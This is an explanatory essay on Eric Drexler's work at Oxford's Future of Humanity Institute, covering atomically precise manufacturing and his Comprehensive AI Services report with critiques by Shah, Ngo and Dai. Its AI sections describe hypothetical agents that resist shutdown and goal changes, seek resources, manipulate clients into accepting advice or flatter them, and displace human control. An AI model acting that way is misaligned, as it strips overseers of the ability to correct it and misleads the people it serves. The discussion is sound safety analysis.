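# Eric Drexler at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2013 to 2024

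## Radical Abundance and the institute Drexler joined

K. Eric Drexler is an American engineer who popularized the idea of nanotechnology. He introduced the word in the mid-1980s for machines that would build objects by positioning molecules with atomic precision. His first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), described the wealth and long lives such machines might bring, and the threat they might pose to life on Earth. MIT gave him a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology in 1991, and his thesis became *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on how the machines could work. In 2011 he joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research group founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005. Over the following decade his main subject shifted from manufacturing to artificial intelligence.

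FHI brought philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists together to study humanity's long-run prospects, including the ways it might go extinct. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that part of this work was to put bounds on what technologies not yet developed could do. Drexler had been asking that kind of question for thirty years. He held a post in an associated project, the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, where he finished his next book, *Radical Abundance*, published in May 2013. By then "nanotechnology" covered carbon nanotubes, fine powders and much else that had little to do with his proposal, so he replaced the word with "atomically precise manufacturing" (APM). APM means making products by guiding molecules into place so that the design fixes the position of each atom.

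### Factories built from molecules

Chemists usually mix their ingredients in a liquid and let random thermal motion bring the molecules together. The molecules then tend to react at their most reactive sites. In APM, a machine would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen site and hold it there until it bonds, a process Drexler calls mechanosynthesis. Living cells already do something similar. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, points to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by positioning building blocks one at a time in an order set by a strand of RNA.

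The rest of the system would look like a factory, with gears, bearings, motors and conveyor belts. Small devices would join molecules into blocks, larger devices would join the blocks into components, and so on up to a finished car. Philip Bowermaster, in his review of the book, *The Reluctant Visionary* (FEE, 2013), writes that each stage makes parts about half the size of the next stage's, at about twice the speed. Halving a metre about thirty times gives a nanometre.

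A machine of length *L* whose parts move at speed *v* takes roughly *L/v* to complete one cycle, so smaller machines cycle faster. The mass a machine handles per cycle and its own mass both grow with *L*³, so output per kilogram of machinery is proportional to *v/L*. If everything shrinks a millionfold in length and speed stays constant, each kilogram of machinery produces a million times as much. In the book, Drexler asks readers to imagine the world enlarged ten million times and time slowed by the same factor. At that scale, according to the August 2013 review on the website Fourmilab, a transistor is about the size of an iPad and a whole microchip is the size of Belgium.

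Drexler gave a worked figure to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which published its notes as *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). Suppose a conveyor moves molecules at 10 centimetres per second, with one nanometre between them. Then

$$\frac{0.1\ \text{m/s}}{10^{-9}\ \text{m}} = 10^{8}\ \text{molecules per second}$$

pass each device. He cut this by a factor of 100, to a million operations per second, to allow for everything else a factory must do. At that rate, he estimated, a metre-scale factory could make the parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling. The estimate hangs together. A cube of diamond 100 nanometres on a side contains about 180 million atoms, so a device of that size adding one atom per operation would process its own mass in about three minutes. *Nanosystems* has a slower figure, one kilogram of product in under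 10,000 seconds.

He expected low costs because the inputs would be common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and because one box would replace a global supply chain. He guessed that the process would use five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum of energy, comparable to extracting metal from ore. The factories could also make more factories, so the equipment would become cheap. The Lifeboat Foundation post *Ray Kurzweil interviews the Father of Nanotechnology Eric Drexler* cites a cost from the book of roughly 20 cents per kilogram. That figure is for a mature industry and excludes the cost of developing it.

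### Exploratory engineering

Nobody could build any of this in 2013, and Drexler did not claim otherwise. His method, which he called exploratory engineering, used known physics to work out what a technology not yet built could do, without predicting when anyone would build it. Drexler describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law" in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*. Drexler's model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who by 1903 had shown on paper that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. Tsiolkovsky did not know how to make the engines, but he could show that no physical law ruled them out.

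The method allows the engineer to use only well-understood phenomena and requires wide margins wherever knowledge is imprecise. Heat, for example, makes nanoscale parts jiggle, and a large enough jiggle could push a part into the wrong position. Drexler therefore required energy barriers of more than 50 *k*T, where *k*T is the typical thermal energy of a particle. The chance of crossing a barrier falls exponentially with its height, and at 50 *k*T it is about *e*⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²², per attempt.

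The rules also led Drexler to design with stiff, diamond-like solids, because a computer can model them reliably. Much of the later quarrel goes back to that choice. Proteins are floppy, and small errors in the physics can change a prediction of how they fold. But laboratories can make proteins, while Drexler concedes that stiff solids like these are among the hardest targets for synthesis. When machines are chosen because they are easy to model, analysis can show that they would work if someone had them, but not that there is an affordable way to make the first one.

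He relied for that on a chain of intermediate machines, an idea he had published in 1981, when he proposed protein design as the starting point. In the version he gave Open Philanthropy, the first machine is a kind of 3D printer that assembles itself from biological molecules and operates in water. Its working tip is a few molecules wide, and motors that respond to light move the head in steps of about a nanometre. The head strips a protective chemical group from a chosen site on a surface, and a building block drifting in the solution then attaches there, so the head does not pick anything up. Such printers would make better printers from tougher materials, and engineers would gradually replace the water with mechanical transport until they had a dry factory. DNA is a second possible construction material, because researchers can already design strands that fold into chosen three-dimensional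 shapes.

### Why the replicators disappeared

Drexler's 1986 machines were "assemblers", tiny robots with arms and onboard computers that could copy themselves. They gave rise to the "grey goo" scenario, in which runaway replicators consume the biosphere. *Radical Abundance* drops them, mostly for engineering reasons. A blogger's *Book Review* explains that enclosing a molecule in a channel restrains its thermal motion better than holding it at the end of an arm. The layout of a production line also sets the order of operations, so the line doesn't need the general-purpose computer that accounted for most of the atoms in the 1986 robot.

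A factory of this type can still reproduce, but only as a whole. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes it as a population of specialist devices, none of which can copy itself alone. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that grey goo therefore has nothing to do with APM, and that dangerous products would have to be made deliberately. He worried more about those. The ability to make accurate weapons for a fraction of today's cost could start an arms race, and *Radical Abundance* uses the term "catastrophic success" for the economic upheaval that would follow if goods became nearly free.

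The blogger had expected Drexler to admit that the nanobots he now found tiresome came from his own first book, but found no such admission. The criticism seems fair because, although Drexler had changed the design by 1992, the popular first book was the one people had read.

### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was the best-known critic. He made two objections in 2001. The first, "fat fingers", was that a machine would need several manipulators around the reacting atoms to control a reaction, and there would be no room for them because manipulators are also made of atoms. The second, "sticky fingers", was that the atoms would bond to the manipulator and not release. The two men debated the objections in letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* for the chemists'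 magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded without anything gripping them. Smalley accepted the comparison but objected that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of what modern technology needs. He asked what chemistry would do an enzyme's job without water. Drexler replied that controlling the position of molecules can replace much of what a solvent does. It keeps them away from the wrong partners, and nearby chemical groups, fixed in place, can reproduce the effects of the liquid. If a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer chooses another.

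The argument in Smalley's last letter has held up better than his "fingers" argument. He said that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the desired one, and that he had seen no convincing argument that the reliable reactions would make more than a "very, very short list". Theory alone cannot settle how long that list is, and there have been few experiments. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) highlights a 2003 experiment in which a Japanese group used the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove and replace single silicon atoms on a silicon surface at 78 kelvin. This was mechanosynthesis, and it counters the claim that sticky atoms make the process impossible. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a set of tools for building diamond in the same way, but Rintamaki found no published experiment that directly followed it up.

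Other critics accepted more of the physics but doubted the route. The physicist Richard Jones had given his view of the hard, diamond-like approach in *The future of nanotechnology* (Jones 2004), which calls a popular picture of a nanorobot in a vein "highly implausible". When Open Philanthropy reviewed the field in 2015, Jones, like Drexler, favoured starting with soft, biological materials, but he was sceptical that soft machines could ever lead to hard ones. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who had worked on moving single atoms with microscopes, thought the hard route more promising but expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Drexler's plan depends on getting from soft machines to hard ones, and he told Open Philanthropy that he had not written much about the change from wet to dry systems.

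Official reviews did not resolve the matter. The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but judged that the speed, error rates and range of reactions of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society dismissed the idea, but its reading of the literature was thin and it seems to have been responding to the older idea of assemblers. *Chemical & Engineering News* titled its review of *Radical Abundance* "Delusions of Grandeur". The Academy's verdict is the most defensible of these, because the calculations make APM a serious hypothesis that only laboratory work can take further.

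### The forecasts, and where the technology stands

Drexler's predicted dates have held up less well than his physics. According to the essay *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, he predicted in 1986 that assemblers would arrive within 30 years, or by 2016. Critics also fault his 1995 forecasts of assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of frozen patients by 2026.

By his Oxford years Drexler had become careful about timelines. The Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* (2014) reports that he told an Oxford audience in January 2014 that the time needed to reach APM "is unknown", and warned policymakers not to rely on it to solve climate change. A year later he said that a well-organised programme might produce nanofactories within ten years but that he did not expect it, and none were built in that time. In its summary of *Radical Abundance*,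 by contrast, the publisher promised that "we will soon have the power" to make far more at lower cost.

The book blames politics for the failure of the early forecast. The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space* summarizes the book as saying that the US National Nanotechnology Initiative began with atomic precision among its aims, dropped every reference to it by 2004, and spent its billions on anything sufficiently small. Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress was slow mainly because the science is hard. Drexler later lent this view some support in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, where he says that protein design, the first step of his 1981 plan, proved "remarkably difficult" and held the field up for 40 years. A larger share of the nanotechnology budget might have shortened the wait, but deep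 learning eventually removed the obstacle.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and newer generative models now let researchers design proteins that fold as intended. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold. But at the end of 2026 there is still no nanofactory. Rintamaki surveyed the experiments in 2024 and found that nobody had made even a motor by mechanosynthesis. Drexler himself describes a long series of developments still to come, beginning with engineering whole systems out of proteins and continuing through several generations of materials and devices.

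Some specialists think the chain would not lead to anything like his design. In the discussion under *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a physicist whose doctorate was in scanning tunnelling microscopy argued that stray gas contaminates reactive surfaces even in an excellent vacuum, and that small clumps of atoms keep shifting between arrangements. Another commenter replied that these are engineering problems, and that driving a mechanism with 20 times the typical thermal energy, for instance, makes it almost impossible for heat to push it backwards. The physicist accepted that a superintelligent AI might solve many of these problems, but suspected that its solution would look quite different from Drexler's. Drexler now ranks the subject below AI, writing that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary."

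Drexler also worked at FHI on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so many stars. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), he, Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord replaced single best guesses about the chances of life and intelligence with the full range of scientific uncertainty. They found a substantial probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

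### The superintelligent agent

While Drexler was finishing *Radical Abundance*, FHI was turning towards AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, and a study group discussed Bostrom's drafts. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and became a bestseller, and FHI and much of the new field of AI safety adopted its framing of the danger.

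The book centres on a unitary agent, a single AI system that pursues its own long-term goals. Bostrom also considered systems that only answer questions or serve as tools, but he doubted these limits would remove the danger, because a powerful enough search for solutions might find harmful plans nobody had asked for.

The usual way to model an agent of this kind is utility maximisation. A utility function *U* gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected score:

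$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*. The agent gives no weight to anything that *U* leaves out. In Bostrom's example, an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence has no reason to spare a forest or a city that it could turn into paperclips.

According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent system would not necessarily see that this is a stupid goal, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding means to an end, and that skill does not select the end. The thesis concerns what is possible, not which goals engineers are likely to produce, so a critic can accept it and still think the paperclip maximiser improbable.

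Instrumental convergence is the reason to expect conflict. Agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, because those means are useful for nearly any goal. An agent that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither could then pursue its goal. They also have reason to acquire money, computing power and raw materials, and to prevent anyone from rewriting their goals. As Sandberg summarises the two theses, there is no guarantee that a highly intelligent system will be benevolent, and dangerous behaviour may be common unless designers take steps to avoid it.

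The last element is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design, becomes better at designing, and improves itself again. Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a ratio,

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort and skill going into improving it, and *R* is how strongly it resists improvement. While people do the work, *O* changes slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, *O* rises with *I*, and if *R* stays constant the growth is exponential. Bostrom thought the change from roughly human ability to far beyond it might take only days or even hours, in which case the leading project could gain an advantage that no rival could overcome. Its makers would have to get one agent's goals right before it became too powerful to correct. That conclusion depends on general intelligence arriving as a single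 agent, an assumption Drexler rejected in his 2019 report.

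## The 2019 report: general intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler wrote his alternative to the superintelligent agent piecemeal, in Google Docs that he shared with AI safety researchers between December 2016 and November 2018. FHI published them together in January 2019 as *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report of about 210 pages and 40 short chapters. Most of the chapter titles are full sentences, so the table of contents also serves as a summary. Drexler apologises in the report for terminology that shifts from one document to the next. He calls the drafts "widely-read", though the AI safety writer Wei Dai remembers them as semi-private in a comment under Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

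The AI researcher Richard Ngo noticed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that Drexler had made a similar substitution in his earlier work on nanotechnology, where he replaced the self-copying robot with a factory that can reproduce as a whole although none of its devices can copy itself. His AI work likewise replaced the self-improving agent with a research process that can improve as a whole without any of its programs rewriting itself.

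### Automating AI research

Drexler starts from the way people make AI systems, which is research and development. The central argument has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that still need people are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research.

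The conclusion follows if the first premise is true, and Drexler adopts that premise as a hypothesis without arguing for it. Someone who doubts that AI will ever match people can reject the premise. But Bostrom's scenario assumes a machine that outperforms people at everything, so anyone worried about that machine has accepted the premise.

Drexler then argues that automating AI research requires no agent. The research divides into jobs such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips, none of which requires a system that can do everything. Developers can use a better training method to retrain their research tools, and the improved tools help find the next method sooner. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement. By 2017 there were already small examples. Researchers had used reinforcement learning, which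 trains a system by rewarding successful actions, to discover new network designs and new versions of the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters.

Drexler accepts that the feedback from AI improving AI could become explosively fast. But he argues that packing all the research skills into one autonomous program would make the job harder, because its builders would still have to create every skill and then make them work together as a self-directing whole. He also argues that in the runaway scenario, a system becomes good at improving AI before it becomes dangerous, so its makers would first have a powerful research tool they could use for ordinary development.

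Drexler thinks people could supervise even a very fast research process. They might slow it down by taking part in each step, but they can set its aims and monitor its results without doing so. Developing products for use in the world involves people more closely, because part of the work is finding out what they want.

### The forecast against the evidence of 2026

Nearly eight years later, AI is measurably speeding up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.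 METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Analyses of the benchmarks give speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

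Drexler treated research as a set of tasks and predicted that AI would take them over bit by bit, as is now happening. The research group Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. AI has already taken over coding, which is a large part of the work. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from the newsletter Import AI, reports that most of the people its author meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have them write the tests and check the code too.

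He also expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", and early evidence supports this. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases its title claim on two case studies. It accepts that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, but cautions that AI research benchmarks cover only narrow tasks of that kind. Much of METR's evidence has the same limitation.

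A simple formula shows why the remaining tasks matter. Suppose research tasks follow one another, and AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster while the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI did half the work of research instantly, research would only double in speed, and if it did 90%, research would go ten times faster. An explosion therefore requires AI to do nearly all the work, including inventing new methods.

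The evidence also fits Drexler's picture because staff use existing models to help build their successors, and no model has to rewrite itself. But he expected "diverse, specialized AI tools", and the companies rely heavily on general-purpose models that can do many of these jobs. He also wrote that the pace could be "readily controlled". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its own acceleration in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Supervision from outside the loop may be technically possible, but competing companies still have to agree to use it.

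### Comparing a computer with a brain

In chapter 40, Drexler argues that affordable machines were already powerful enough for human-level AI, so the cost of computing power need not stall automated research. His reference machine is an Nvidia system that cost about $150,000 in 2017 and performed roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second (1 PFLOP/s).

He avoids guessing how many operations a neuron is worth. Instead, he takes a narrow task that machines and people both perform, and compares the share of the brain it would occupy with the share of the machine:

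$$R = \frac{\text{share of the brain}}{\text{share of the machine}}$$

Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu, needed about 10⁹ operations per second (1 GFLOP/s) to transcribe one speaker in real time. That is a millionth of the machine. Drexler puts the relevant part of the cortex at a little over 1% of the brain, and supposes that this task would need a tenth of it, or about a thousandth of the brain. So

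$$R = \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-6}} = 1{,}000$$

and by this measure the machine has the capacity of about 1,000 brains. The same method gives about 100 for image recognition and 100 for translation. Drexler's overall conclusion is more cautious, a ratio of about 10 or more.

The brain shares are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. On the speech comparison, the machine would fall short of one brain only if the brain did the equivalent work with less than a millionth of its capacity, or roughly 86,000 of its 86 billion neurons. Estimates based on simulating the brain give much lower machine-to-brain ratios, but copying how a brain works may take far more computation than matching what it does. Drexler calculates that Sandberg and Bostrom's simulation estimates imply ratios from 1 down to one ten-millionth, depending on how much biological detail the simulation includes.

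Modern language models are consistent with Drexler's view of how much computation it takes to run AI. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so producing ten tokens a second would take about 0.2% of the reference machine's arithmetic capacity. Drexler calculated that the machine could train the speech and image systems in hours and the translation system in weeks, but a training run of 10²⁵ operations, a scale that the largest language models passed some years ago, would occupy it for about 300 years. He did allow for computationally intensive training, reasoning that developers need to do it only once and can then copy the result as often as they like.

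### How a collection becomes general

Drexler uses the name Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) for what this research would produce. A service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Its client may be a person or another program. For example, the vision system in a self-driving car serves the system that steers.

A collection of services could amount to general intelligence only if it could add new ones, because someone could always think of a task that no fixed set covers. Creating a new service is also a task, so a service can do that too. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. A development service could identify what the doctors need, find an existing image-reading system, retrain it on the new scans, and test the result. Neither the scan reader nor the development service has to be able to do everything.

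Generality therefore belongs to the whole collection of services. Drexler (2019) wrote in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico that January, that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". Researchers often picture AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a single system.

In chapter 39 he suggests how such a collection might route its work. Neural networks represent images or sentences as lists of numbers that act as coordinates, with similar items close together. If tasks and services had coordinates in the same space, a program could send each task to the nearest suitable service. Each service would cover a region of the space. A task that fell in a gap between regions would go to a development service, which would take more time and resources the first time because it would have to gather data and train something new. Alibaba already used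 a version of this matching in 2018 to recommend products from a catalogue of billions of items.

Drexler presents CAIS partly as a description of how AI was developing and partly as advice about how to develop it. Companies could build general AI in another way, which would count against the description without showing that the approach he advised was unworkable or less safe.

### Translation and the limits of a task

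Machine translation is Drexler's main example of a service that could be superintelligent without being dangerous. A perfect translator would need to know an enormous amount, since it could not translate a chemistry textbook well without understanding chemistry, or a novel without understanding people's motives. Yet its job is only to turn one text into another, and the job ends when the translation is done.

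Google's translation systems already showed some of this pattern. One network learned to translate 12 language pairs using 278 million parameters, no more than the version for a single pair. Researchers found that inside the network, sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns of numbers in different languages. The network had learned something about meaning, but it did not use that knowledge to pursue plans of its own. No one had written a formal definition of translation, but the training examples and the scoring method defined the task well enough.

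The translation example shows that broad knowledge does not by itself produce broad goals. Other valuable tasks may not have such a clear end, and Drexler leaves open how many of them resemble translation.

He also distinguishes learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, and in people the two abilities usually go together. But an expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate the two. They can train a system, freeze it, test it and distribute identical copies, so a highly competent system need not keep changing after release. Today's language models partly follow this pattern. Their parameters normally stay fixed during use, although a model can learn a new task from examples in a conversation.

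### Why bounded systems need not seek power

Bostrom argues that an agent would seek resources and self-preservation because they help with almost any long-term goal. Drexler replies in chapter 19 that the orthogonality thesis weakens this argument. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence in the next two seconds, and acquiring a data centre next year would not help it do that.

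However, the argument works only when the task has limits on time and resources as well as a narrow goal. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, in a conversation around 1990, that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess might convert every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a narrow subject, but "the best possible game" sets no limit on effort.

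In chapter 8 he argues that stronger optimisation can help enforce such limits. A race car is no good for carrying a busload of passengers, because its designers have removed everything that does not make it faster. Developers could likewise choose the AI system *S* that maximises

$$Q(S) - \lambda C(S)$$

where *Q* is the quality of its work on the task, *C* is the cost of the resources it uses, and *λ* sets how heavily cost counts. An ability that adds cost without improving quality lowers the score, so strong optimisation removes it. Drexler concluded that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path".

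This has turned out to be a poor description of AI products. Developers found that training one large model on many subjects improved its performance on each, so breadth raised *Q* by enough to justify the extra resources it required. The same language model can now translate a letter, plan a route and write a program. Drexler's reasoning still applies where unrelated abilities require substantial resources and don't help with the task, but that is true less often than he expected.

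Chapter 6 addresses the worry that the collection might behave like one powerful agent even if each service is safe. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions, such as having no circular preferences, acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. A group of services need not meet these conditions, even if each service does.

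Majority voting gives a simple case. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C as follows:

| Service | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. A utility function for the group would have to satisfy *U*(A) > *U*(B) > *U*(C) > *U*(A), which is impossible. Drexler also points out that disagreement can be useful. A client may want one system to propose a plan and a rival system to look for flaws in it, and can consult either one separately. His argument shows that a group of agents need not act as a single agent, but some groups still might, and he says this possibility deserves concern.

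### Leaving strategy to people

Drexler concedes in chapter 27 that competition will push people to hand over control to AI systems where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. He thinks quality matters more than speed in strategy. American nuclear strategy, for instance, provides for an almost immediate counterstrike, but officials have planned and revised it over decades. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a leader can pick one quickly. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority because they would gain little by giving it up.

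A leader who only approves an AI system's advice may have little real control, especially if the system is good at persuasion. Chapter 25 offers a partial remedy. Suppose developers reward an adviser according to the results it brings about, and advice that the client rejects achieves nothing. Its expected score is then

$$P(\text{accepted}) \times E[\text{value} \mid \text{accepted}]$$

and it can raise that score by manipulating the client into saying yes. If developers reward only the second factor, the value of the advice assuming that the client follows it, persuasion earns nothing. The remedy removes one incentive to manipulate, but Drexler warns that the market may restore it, since customers might prefer the adviser that flatters them.

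### The risks in Drexler's own list

In chapter 14, Drexler warned that AI services could help criminals and other hostile people do more harm, and that legitimate uses could threaten jobs, privacy and military stability. AI could also make games more addictive and tell people what they want to hear. He thought such problems might arrive sooner than most people expected, because automated research would bring new capabilities quickly.

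Dangerous agents also remain a risk. Services that can build almost anything could build one on request, and a group of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler singles out the case in which builders deliberately give a highly adaptable system an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. That task would lack the limits that make a translator safe.

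## The dispute over agency: Shah, Ngo, Dai and Drexler's replies

Many readers learned about Drexler's report from the summary that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah posted in January 2019. By then Shah had read the report three or four times because he had trouble understanding it. He agreed that collections of services would probably arrive before a unitary agent, but he did not think they would stay ahead.

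### One network or many parts

His main reason was the success of end-to-end training, in which developers give a single network the raw input and score only its final output, so that training determines every step in between. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained this way had outperformed systems that engineers assembled from separately designed parts, and robotics seemed to be following. Structured systems tend to come first because they need less computing power. Shah expected integrated ones to replace them gradually, once developers had enough data, computing power and model capacity.

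In chapter 17, Drexler had asked what it would mean to train one network end to end to hold a conversation, drive a car and do AI research, when each task has its own inputs and measure of success. Networks at the time struggled to transfer skills from one video game to a similar one. Training for a single task can also miss things that another task would teach. For example, children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a self-driving car might do better to use a separate model of how people behave.

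In chapters 12 and 13, Drexler argues more broadly against the unitary agent. He says customers pay for particular services, and a collection of systems can supply them all while letting independent systems check one another's work. An agent would need the same abilities inside one program. Drexler told Shah by email that people expect agents to be more flexible and efficient because of "an illusion of simplicity", in which the agent looks simple only because its mechanism is hidden.

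Shah accepted that an agent's mechanism is hidden. But hidden complexity adds little work for developers if training produces it. Drexler's argument shows that a general agent must be complicated inside, but it doesn't establish whether anyone has to design that complexity.

Shah also thought Drexler had overstated the difference between learning and competence, because a network with frozen parameters may still learn and plan while in use. For example, if it can write to an external memory, it can develop, over many steps, a plan that nobody saw during testing.

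After corresponding with Drexler, Shah reduced the dispute to whether advanced systems will be made of separate parts that people can inspect or be opaque and integrated, and whether integrated systems will pursue long-term goals. The two disagreed about integration but were closer on goals. Shah thought it reasonable to expect that even integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks, and so would not search for long-term plans. He still worried about inner optimisers, which are networks that training has turned into planners with their own objectives.

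One commenter described a middle case in which a translator, a keyboard's auto-correct and several text classifiers are separate services but share one language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah worried that the shared model would become harder for people to interpret as it adapted to all of them.

### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo talked with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He argued that a powerful service is hard to make safe, even by itself, and that weak services, though easier to make safe, are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

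He used his own blog post as an example of a task that cannot be divided. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and kept revising that impression. He could not see how several services could share the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it could pass its understanding to another that wrote essays.

Ngo accepted the use of modules but objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, each module's job, because learned structures were already outperforming human-designed ones. Without that requirement, however, the term "service" loses its meaning. Each lobe of a human brain would count as a service, and the lobes together would still be as dangerous as any other agent.

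Even a set of safe services needs something to combine them. Ngo argued that for unfamiliar tasks, the coordinating service would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning ability, and enough time to complete complicated projects. Such a service would be close to the unitary agent, and if it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

Shah replied that a system can have broad understanding without broad goals, as translation shows, and that the coordinator could itself be made up of bounded services. People could also monitor which services it used and limit the information each one received. Ngo had expected this answer, and the two agreed that the dispute depended on how well complex tasks can be divided.

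They also disagreed about how long people would stay in charge. Ngo expected companies to drop a chief executive who could not improve on an AI system's advice, and to end up with one system pursuing a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Shah compared the executive to a driver using Google Maps, who nearly always follows the directions but checks that the road is open. Ngo answered that, in that case, the AI system is running the company and the people have become its board of directors.

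Ngo thought, though less confidently, that researchers should concentrate on agents even if services came first. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, more than the four and a half removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths. Shah pointed out that one person was then working on Drexler's model, compared with tens to hundreds working on agents, so the model could deserve more attention even if it wasn't the likelier future.

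Scott Alexander, who reviewed the report on his blog Slate Star Codex in August 2019, also expected pressure to build agents eventually and did not understand why Drexler disagreed. But he thought that if superintelligent services came first, they could help people deal with hostile agents later.

### Time to prepare

Drexler argues in chapter 32 that before anyone builds a dangerous agent, people could use superintelligent services to design defences against it. Some AI systems would invent attacks and others would look for ways to block them, in simulations biased in the attacker's favour. Governments or others could then set up surveillance and security systems with a wide margin of safety. Drexler calls this "unopposed preparation".

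Wei Dai asked where the time for it would come from, since someone could connect existing services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as the services were good enough. Drexler concedes in chapter 12 that advanced services would lower the barriers to building an agent, and that someone will probably build one unless others prevent it.

Shah suggested that Drexler would not expect such an agent to be much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that chapter 32 would then be unnecessary, since police and armies equipped with the same services could deal with the agent. The best reason for a delay that Dai found in the report was a remark that agents, unlike services, require conceptual breakthroughs. Shah gave a fuller reason, which was that existing methods produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and it was unclear how to build a very long-term planner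 with them. But it was also unclear how to build many of the services Drexler described, and Dai saw no reason why this breakthrough should come last.

Dai had the better of this argument. For the plan to work, the gap between the first superintelligent services and the first dangerous agent must be long enough to build defences around the world. Drexler gives reasons why services should come first, but hardly any for how long the gap would last.

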